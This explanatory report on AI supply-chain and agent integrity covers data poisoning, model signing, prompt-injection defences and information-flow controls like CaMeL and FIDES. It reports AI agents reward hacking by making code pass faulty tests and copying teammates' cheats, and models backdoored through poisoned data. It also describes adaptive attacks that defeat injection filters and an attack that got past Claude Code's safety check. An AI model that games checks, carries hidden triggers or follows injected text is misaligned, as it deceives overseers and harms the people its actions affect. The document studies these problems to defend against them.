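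*L* is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger, and *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. *q* is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones apart from the trigger and the trait, and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises *L* to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76 per cent.

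The same method also produced more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI cheating on tasks to satisfy a grader, together with a prompt that asked for cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time when given that prompt. When clean examples made up 80 per cent of the training set, the rate was 15.7 per cent.

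The researchers constructed the data for these experiments and used small language models, but the results show why a developer should not approve a supplier's data just because a model trained on it alone behaves well. The developer's own clean data might complete the backdoor. Automated screening can fail too. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data written by an AI could pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned.

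Later training on clean data does not reliably disable a backdoor either. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor that had worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found the opposite with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Poisoned examples had taught agents to consult a tool that the attacker controlled, but they almost never did so before the reinforcement learning. Because the tool gave correct answers, using it earned more reward, and the backdoor's success rate on familiar kinds of task rose from at most 0.2 per cent to between 40 and 98 per cent.

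### Why a backdoor is hard to find in the weights

An engineer who suspects a conventional program can read its code and may find the line that sends passwords to an attacker. A model has no equivalent line to find, because each training step slightly adjusts many weights and each weight contributes to many answers. The effect of 250 documents is therefore mixed with the effects of millions of others, and no single weight looks wrong.

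Ordinary tests do little to detect poisoning, because a poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model.

Guessing the trigger is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years, and the trigger might be longer than three tokens.

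Researchers have looked for ways to detect poisoning without the trigger. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) estimates how much each training example affects a model's answers and looks for examples whose influence is suspicious when the text's sentiment is reversed. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) identified a planted trait in a controlled test that used known sets of poisoned and clean data.

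Results are weaker in settings closer to a customer's. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal calculations, but a method that did not use the trigger worked no better than random adjustments. Zhang found that AI auditors had a precision of only 4.5 per cent, so about 9 in every 200 alarms would be real.

A developer who finds a backdoor may not have a clean copy of the model to restore. If the poisoned documents were in the pretraining data, every later version of the model may contain the backdoor. The developer may have to remove those documents and repeat most of the training.

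### What hashes and signatures can prove

Hashes and digital signatures deal well with a narrower problem, which is whether anyone has changed a file since its developer approved it. To check a downloaded model, a developer and a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. The developer runs each file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint.
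2. The developer lists the fingerprints and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should have.
3. The hospital gets the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, from a source it trusts.
4. The hospital uses the public key to check the signature on the list. It then calculates the fingerprints of its own files and compares them with the list.

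The signature matters because an attacker who can replace the weights on a website can often replace a list of fingerprints on the same site, but cannot sign the new list without the private key.

If every check succeeds, the hospital has the files that someone with the developer's private key signed, but it does not know whether those files were sound when they were signed. The developer could have signed any of the poisoned models in these experiments, and the signature would be valid, as SolarWinds' was on its corrupted update. Someone who stole the private key could also sign any file.

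The fingerprint check also stops working when someone changes a model for a good reason. If the hospital compresses the weights to fit on a smaller machine, the fingerprints no longer match, so whoever compresses the model needs to test it and sign the new version. A hospital that rents a model over the internet cannot run the check.

### What a provenance record adds

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what has been done to it. For a model, the record might include the name of the base model and the fingerprints of the training data, training code and finished weights. Each organization signs the part it is responsible for.

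Suppose a developer learns in June that a supplier sold it poisoned examples in March. If it kept good records, it can find every model that used those examples and warn the hospitals that run them. Otherwise, it may not know which models to withdraw.

Hashes are also useful for training sets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of containing the pictures. An attacker can buy an expired web domain and replace its pictures after the people who compiled the set have checked them. If the set includes a hash of each original picture, a developer who downloads the pictures later can detect the swap. But the developer will also reject pictures that a site has harmlessly resized.

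A signed provenance record can still be false, because the signature only shows who made it. In principle, an auditor could check the record by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but for a large model this would cost as much as the original training. The weights also often would not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

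An accurate record of where training data came from can still describe a poisoned dataset. If a developer collected 250 malicious pages from the web, the record would give their addresses and the dates of collection, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to suspect those pages.

### Current guidance on signing and data security

In May 2025, American security agencies, including the NSA, published guidance on AI data security with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They advised organizations to choose reliable sources, track where data comes from, check hashes when storing and moving it, and sign trusted versions. They treated poisoned data as a separate risk that also requires checking the content.

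The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software signs a list of hashes covering all of a model's files, because an attacker could also do damage by changing a settings file or the table that converts text into tokens. Developers can sign with their own long-term key or use Sigstore, a service that issues a certificate lasting a few minutes after the signer logs in. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, much as Certificate Transparency logs website certificates. Developers who use Sigstore have no long-term key for an attacker to steal, but an attacker who takes over a developer's account could still sign a model.

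Following this guidance would make it much harder to swap a signed model for a poisoned one. It would protect less against the attacks that Souly and colleagues studied, in which the developer unknowingly collects the poisoned data. A valid signature might even make that problem worse if customers take it to mean that someone has found the model safe.

### What the 2026 attacks on cryptography mean for signatures

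Most signatures in use today rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could work out a developer's private key from the public key and sign altered weights in the developer's name. The 2025 guidance therefore recommended signatures designed to resist quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the older methods.

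Two results in 2026 raised doubts about some of the replacements. Both concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice signatures are secure only if certain problems about these grids are too hard to solve.

HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack in 60 hours of work. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. As with the weakened browser keys of the 1990s, each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits of strength to 64 divides that work by about 18 billion billion.

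The attack on HAWK recovered the key of a reduced version, HAWK-256, in under four hours on one server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). It did not extend to other signature schemes that NIST was considering. HAWK's designers soon withdrew the scheme from the competition, as *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reported. The discovery affected no production system, so it did not put any signed models at risk.

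The second result, which Anthropic published on 30 November, matters more because it concerns the kind of lattice behind ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has already made a standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that some organizations have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly than expected as the lattice gets larger. If *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts stays fixed, the time grows roughly as

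*n*^(*c* · log₂ *n*)

for some constant *c*. When *n* is 256 this equals 2^(64*c*), and when *n* is 512 it equals 2^(81*c*). Doubling *n* therefore raises the exponent by about a quarter, whereas cryptographers had expected it to roughly double.

The formula describes growth and gives little indication of how much computation an attack on a real key would need. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Older attacks need far less computation, but even those are far beyond anyone's reach. The group, a panel of cryptographers, expects the new attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards.

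On 2 December, American agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The next day, NIST announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to adopt the standards faster, starting with the systems at highest risk.

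A developer who waited for certainty before changing how it signs models would rely longer on signatures that are more vulnerable to quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends systems that can switch schemes quickly and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A developer could sign each model with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions instead of lattices. A forger would then have to break both schemes if the hospital's software requires two valid signatures, but only the weaker scheme if it accepts either one.

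Breaking a signature scheme does not alter a model that a hospital has already checked and stored safely, whereas a spy can copy encrypted records today and read them years later if someone breaks the encryption. But once the signature scheme is broken, a forger could produce a different file with a signature that appears to date from 2026. A hospital that expects to keep a model for ten years should therefore store the model's hash somewhere an intruder cannot change it, and ask the developer to sign the model again before the old scheme becomes unsafe.

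## Why integrity is hard for AI agents

A hospital can check that its copy of a model is the one the developer signed, but an agent running on that model will read emails, web pages and files that nobody has checked. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier argue that this makes today's agents insecure by design. The OODA loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who divided a fighter pilot's decisions into four repeated steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

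An agent that manages a hospital's appointments goes through similar steps. It reads an email (observe), interprets it using what the model learned in training (orient), chooses a tool (decide) and calls it (act). Then it reads the result and starts again. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their radar because fooling it took stealth aircraft or jamming equipment, whereas anyone can write an email with false claims in it.

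### The argument in four premises

Raghavan and Schneier's case rests on four premises:

1. An agent must read untrusted sources to be useful.
2. The model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data.
3. The agent acts on what it reads.
4. The agent's memory carries corruption forward into later tasks.

The first three are enough for one attack to succeed, and the fourth lets the same attack do damage more than once.

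The first premise is truer of some agents than others. Kim and colleagues distinguish agents that use no outside data, agents that use a few chosen sources and agents that may read anything. Few useful agents completely avoid text written by strangers. A hospital could limit its agent to the booking database, for example, but that database includes the reasons for visiting that patients type in.

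The third premise explains why the problem is worse for agents than for chatbots. If a malicious email fools a chatbot, the user gets a bad answer and may notice. If fooled the same way, an agent may delete a booking or send out a patient's record before anyone checks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) therefore treats the problem as one of authorization (what the agent may do) as well as recognizing bad text. Raghavan and Schneier add that a faster agent leaves less time for checking.

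### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work for prompts

The second premise is the most important and the most disputed. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, comparing it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a hospital's website asks for a surname and pastes the visitor's answer directly into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query, for example to make it list every patient.

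Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries. The program sends the database a query with a blank where the surname belongs. The database works out the query's structure before filling in the surname, so it can treat the surname only as a value to look up. Nobody has to recognize a malicious surname for this to work. Telephone companies made a similar change. Their networks once carried control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, which let callers forge the tones. The companies later moved the signals to a separate channel.

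A language model has no equivalent of the blank, because the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how to treat them. An attacker can imitate the markers or claim a higher authority. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that current models do not reliably separate instructions from data, even with better prompts or further training.

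Open-ended requests also make it harder to separate instructions from data. If a receptionist asks an agent to "deal with the emails from the pharmacy", the agent has to carry out some of the requests in those emails.

In July 2026 Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection "is impossible in the general case", a stronger claim than he and Raghavan had made the year before. A reader called A Nonny Bunny replied that the paper Schneier relied on was about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different design might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The objection is reasonable, since the evidence comes from models that process a single stream of tokens. But a new design would not remove the ambiguity in the receptionist's request.

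### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried to create the missing boundary by changing prompts, retraining models and filtering inputs and outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve of these defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or with general-purpose attack software.

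Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Their software proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the more promising versions and tried again. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

- Some defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Two of these stopped all but about 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but adaptive attacks got past both more than 95 per cent of the time.
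- Others train the model on examples of attacks. The success rate against one of these, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2 to 96 per cent.
- Filters use a second model to look for malicious text. Three of the four filters failed more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 per cent of the time.
- MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. Attacks beat it 76 per cent of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge.

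Filters failed partly because many successful attacks read like ordinary office rules. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate email. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. In a selected set of cases, the contestants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

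These tests were deliberately hard on the defences, giving attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes letting them see how confident a filter was. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, and a criminal might not make the same effort to attack one small clinic. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

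### How often attacks work on newer models

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection since then. When the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rival models had rates as high as 92 per cent.

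If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were correlated, probably because some test cases were much harder to attack than others. In an extreme example, attacks might work 9.4 per cent of the time on half the test cases and never on the rest. The average success rate per attempt would still be 4.7 per cent, but the attacker could never succeed on more than half the test cases, however many attempts they made.

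Later models show the same pattern at lower rates. The figures below come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark and appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | One attempt | Measured for 15 attempts | Expected for 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
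| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct prompt injections, which a user types, and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

Companies' figures are hard to compare because rankings can depend on the test. In OpenAI's own tests in August, indirect attacks worked 2.94 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.77 per cent on Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna looked slightly safer in those tests but much worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks had a 43.9 per cent success rate after 15 attempts.

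An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting in which the agent works. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

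By July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser had failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would meet, it would be compatible with attacks succeeding about 2 per cent of the time, and attackers do not choose at random.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of the automatic safety check in Claude Code. An outside firm paid by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that system, and it worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small number of trials.

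Rehberger's attack arranged a series of obstacles so that the agent's reasonable steps led it to run the attacker's code. The attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would probably not have stopped it. Similarly, an invoice with a false account number contains no instruction, but an agent that trusts it will pay the wrong person.

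Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in its public contest in November 2026, the success rate per attack attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures do not measure prompt injection alone, because Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, includes attacks that succeeded against leading models from every provider it tested. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such attacks.

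Even an attack that rarely succeeds can claim many victims if it is sent to enough targets. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 hospitals and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of falling for it, about 20 will. The number could be far higher if the hospitals use the same model. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, pointed out that a model's weights stay fixed until the developer changes them, so an attack that works will keep working. An attacker could test different emails on a private copy of the service and send only the one that succeeds.

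### What stays in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. If a stranger's email falsely says that the hospital's clinic no longer opens on Fridays, and the agent saves this as a fact, it may refuse Friday appointments for weeks after the email is gone. Kim and colleagues call this kind of attack memory poisoning, and it can plant false information as well as instructions.

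Raghavan and Schneier argue that there is no good way to clean up afterwards. If the agent summarizes its history, the summary may include the attacker's text. If the hospital wipes the memory, it also loses useful notes, such as which patients need an interpreter. Each time the agent reads a malicious instruction, the instruction also has another chance to work. With a 0.2 per cent chance per reading, it would have a 33 per cent chance of working at least once in 200 independent readings, although the correlation in the Gray Swan results suggests the real figure would be lower.

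A hospital that keeps a provenance record for each note may not face so stark a choice, because it could delete only the notes that came from the malicious email. Summaries also do not always preserve bad behaviour. In one experiment, agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully cheated on their next task in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. However, nobody had designed that cheat to survive in the notes, and an attacker would try to design one that does.

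### Cheating that spreads between agents

That experiment was one of 17 in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which involved 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. It is an integrity failure in the broad sense but not in NIST's classification, which requires an attacker. Raghavan and Schneier list it among the risks at the "decide" step.

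Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not finish the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, for example by making the program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

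Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

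Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record and 34 per cent of the agents that read them cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why accepted cheats spread more. The program itself also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, so even rejected cheats spread.

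Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over the next rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats reached only 12 per cent.

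The timing of a warning made a large difference in smaller teams. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about an accepted cheat. A hospital whose agents share work would therefore do better to check the work before marking it as approved than to correct the record later.

These results may not apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, which Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed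 the rules on their second problem.

### Why extra copies do not restore integrity

Raghavan and Schneier credit encryption for confidentiality and replication for availability, but both remedies do much less for integrity. Replication works well for availability because servers often fail independently. If each of two servers is up 99 per cent of the time, the chance that both are down is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so at least one is up 99.99 per cent of the time. A server that stops responding is also obvious.

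Two agents running the same model offer much less protection than two independent ones, because an email that fools one will probably fool the other. If three independent checkers were each wrong 5 per cent of the time, a majority would be wrong in only 0.7 per cent of cases. If the three always made the same mistakes, the figure would remain 5 per cent. An agent's failure is also harder to see, because it still gives a fluent answer after following a malicious instruction.

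Encryption does not help much either. Raghavan and Schneier ask, "How do you checksum a thought?" Authenticated encryption shows whether anyone altered a message, but no similar calculation can check whether a request in an email fits what the user wanted.

Their conclusion that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations" is wrong if taken literally. On Schneier on Security, A Nonny Bunny objected that people are unreliable too, yet hospitals and shops built on their work are fairly dependable. Schneier's own account of the history of availability supports the objection, since the internet's designers set out to build a reliable network from unreliable parts.

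But hospitals achieve this partly through separation of duties. A pharmacist can catch a doctor's mistake by comparing the prescription with the patient's other drugs. The doctor would catch fewer errors by rereading the prescription. Agents can divide work this way too, since two copies of a model do not always make the same mistakes. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked, but it rejected almost every cheat, presumably because its job was to judge the code and not to get it accepted.

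However, nobody was trying to fool that reviewer. Nasr and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker can look for text that gets past both the agent and its filters. Four independent filters that each missed 10 per cent of attacks would together miss only 0.01 per cent, but that calculation does not apply to an attacker who keeps rewriting one message until all four let it through. Raghavan and Schneier also warn that a second model gives attackers another target. Whether the second model helps depends partly on whether both models must approve an action or either can authorize it alone.

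### Fast, smart and secure

Raghavan and Schneier describe the difficulty as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent has no time to verify what it reads. A smart and secure agent is slow because, Raghavan and Schneier think, AI cannot do the checking. A fast and secure agent has to be limited in what it can do.

The record since 2025 is evidence against a strict version of this rule. Claude Opus 5 resisted injection better than its predecessor without being deliberately limited. Still, Raghavan and Schneier use "secure" to mean that the system verifies its inputs, and a model that attackers can fool 2 per cent of the time when given 15 attempts does not meet that standard. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was too willing to accept authorization claims it could not verify.

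Some tasks avoid the choice because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A reader of the 2025 essay pointed out that software can prove whether a program meets a precise specification, even if an AI wrote the program. This check requires no judgment and can be quick. It doesn't help when the specification is wrong or when the task has none, such as deciding which emails from the pharmacy to act on.

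A system can also require human checks for some actions and not others. Suppose an agent handles 200 emails an hour and a clerk needs one minute to check each proposed action. Checking everything would take the clerk 3 hours and 20 minutes for each hour of the agent's work. If only 5 per cent of the emails lead to an action that could do serious harm, such as changing a prescription or sending out a record, checking those would take 10 minutes. The agent would stay fast for routine work and slow down only where a mistake could do serious harm, provided that something other than the agent decides which actions the clerk checks.

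## Enforcing integrity with rules outside the model

Ordinary software between the model and its tools can determine which actions a clerk has to check. The model proposes a tool call, and the software compares the call with a policy before running it. This software only has to check where information came from or what the agent is about to do, whereas the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated had to recognize malicious text.

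Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor, an idea from Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Kenneth Biba listed three requirements for it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The monitor must check every access, nobody without authority may be able to change it, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy. A language model fails the last requirement because nobody can prove how it will respond to an arbitrary email.

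### Biba's rules for integrity

Biba thought integrity needed its own labels, separate from the secrecy levels of Bell and LaPadula. His example was a database of transport routes. Many people need to read it, so it cannot be very secret, but military planners would depend on its accuracy in a national emergency. No single level can allow everyone to read the database while preventing almost everyone from changing it.

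The strict version of his model, which Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, sets out for students, is the mirror image of the secrecy rules:

- **No reading down.** A program may not read data with a lower integrity level than its own.
- **No writing up.** A program may not change data with a higher integrity level than its own.

Let *i*(*x*) be the integrity level of *x*. A program *s* may read document A only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(A), and may write to document B only if *i*(B) ≤ *i*(*s*). Information can therefore pass from A to B through *s* only if *i*(B) ≤ *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(A). Information can never reach a file more trusted than its source, however many programs handle it.

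Under the strict version, an assistant with the authority to make payments could not read a stranger's email at all. Biba also described a "low-water mark" version, in which a program may read anything but its own level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

*i*(*s*) after reading A = min(*i*(*s*) before, *i*(A))

The ban on writing up then applies to the new, lower level. Biba admitted that this had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program that read one doubtful file could lose the ability to change files it needed for its own work, and the only remedy was to restart it.

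### An invoice from an unknown sender

Suppose a hospital's finance assistant uses two levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and only a program at level 1 may make payments. A clerk asks the assistant to summarize the new email, which includes an invoice for £1,000 from a sender the hospital does not know. The clerk then types "Pay it."

| Step | Level of the new information | Assistant's level | Can it pay? |
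|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks for a summary | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The assistant reads the invoice | 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 | No |
| The clerk asks it to pay | 1 | min(0, 1) = 0 | No, the monitor blocks the payment |
| The clerk checks the account and the amount, then approves | 1 | 0 | Yes, but only this payment |

The clerk's request is trusted, but it does not restore the assistant's integrity level, because the proposed payment also depends on the invoice. A stranger supplied the account number, and hidden text in the invoice may have changed the amount. The monitor does not check whether the invoice is fraudulent, so it would also block payment of a legitimate one.

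The clerk's approval has to go straight to the monitor. If the assistant relayed it, an email that fooled the assistant could make it report an approval the clerk never gave. The approval should also cover only one account and one amount, so that the monitor still blocks a payment of £10,000.

The clerk could instead endorse the invoice, which means relabelling it as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, instead of needing ten approvals. But endorsing the invoice would also endorse any instructions hidden in it, so approving the single payment is safer here.

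### How CaMeL and FIDES separate planning from reading

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, build on Simon Willison's two-model design. One model plans the task and calls tools but normally sees no untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, would handle a request to pay the invoice roughly as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
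2. Ordinary software runs the program. At the extraction step, it gives the invoice to the second model, which returns the two values.
3. The software tags each value with its source and with the people who may see it.
4. Before paying, the software checks the tags against the policy. Because the account number came from an unknown sender, it asks the clerk for approval.

Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a step, such as forwarding the clerk's inbox, because the program was complete before either model read the invoice. The text can still change the account number, so the tags are necessary too. The drawback, as Kolluri and colleagues note, is that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. For example, CaMeL could not carry out a request to do whatever the pharmacy's emails ask.

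FIDES, from Microsoft, is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted an older technique in which software labels data by secrecy or trustworthiness and restricts where it may go. FIDES works like this:

1. Each tool labels the data it returns as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it.
2. Anything a model writes inherits the labels of everything the model read. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result.
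3. If new data would lower the planning model's level, FIDES hides the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as "invoice_1".
4. The planning model can pass that name to a tool or have the second model answer a question about the hidden text. FIDES hides the answer too.
5. The planning model may open hidden text, but its level then falls, as in Biba's low-water mark version.
6. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels. Untrusted text must not have influenced a consequential action, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

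FIDES could pay the invoice without exposing the account number to the planning model, by passing the hidden value straight to the payment tool. The decision to pay would be trusted, but the money would still go wherever the stranger chose. A payment policy therefore has to require a trusted account number as well. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest that the recipient should be trusted but the text need not be, so that an agent can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

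The planning model can also receive limited information from an untrusted document. If it has the second model check whether an email contains a meeting request, the second model can output only yes or no. A single yes or no is very unlikely to carry a malicious instruction, so a policy can allow the planning model to act on it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to each field of a tool call. An invoice might supply the reference number, and perhaps the amount if software has checked it against the hospital's order. The account number would have to come from the hospital's supplier list and the approval from the hospital's own records, so the word "approved" in the invoice would not count as approval. The payment as a whole also needs permission, which stops an invoice from causing the same payment twice.

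### How Progent limits each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, and does not label data. One rule might allow payments only to account 12345678 and only up to £1,000. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. It can propose changes as the task goes on. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

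*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow anything the old one blocked. A solver, software that can prove logical statements, checks this condition. If the condition fails, the change needs approval. A malicious email may therefore manipulate the model that writes the rules, but it cannot secretly give the agent new powers.

If the clerk first asked only for a summary of the new email, the rules would cover only reading. Allowing a payment to the account on the invoice would expand them and need approval. But if the clerk began with "Pay the invoice in my inbox," the model would not yet have the account number, so it might write a rule that allows payment to any account. Replacing "any account" with a fraudster's account would then narrow the rule, so the change would take effect automatically. In Shi and colleagues' example, Progent narrows a rule about messages this way after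 a tool returns the user's name on Slack. Progent also supports permanent rules, so a hospital could close the gap with one that allows payments only to known suppliers.

### Results on AgentDojo

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

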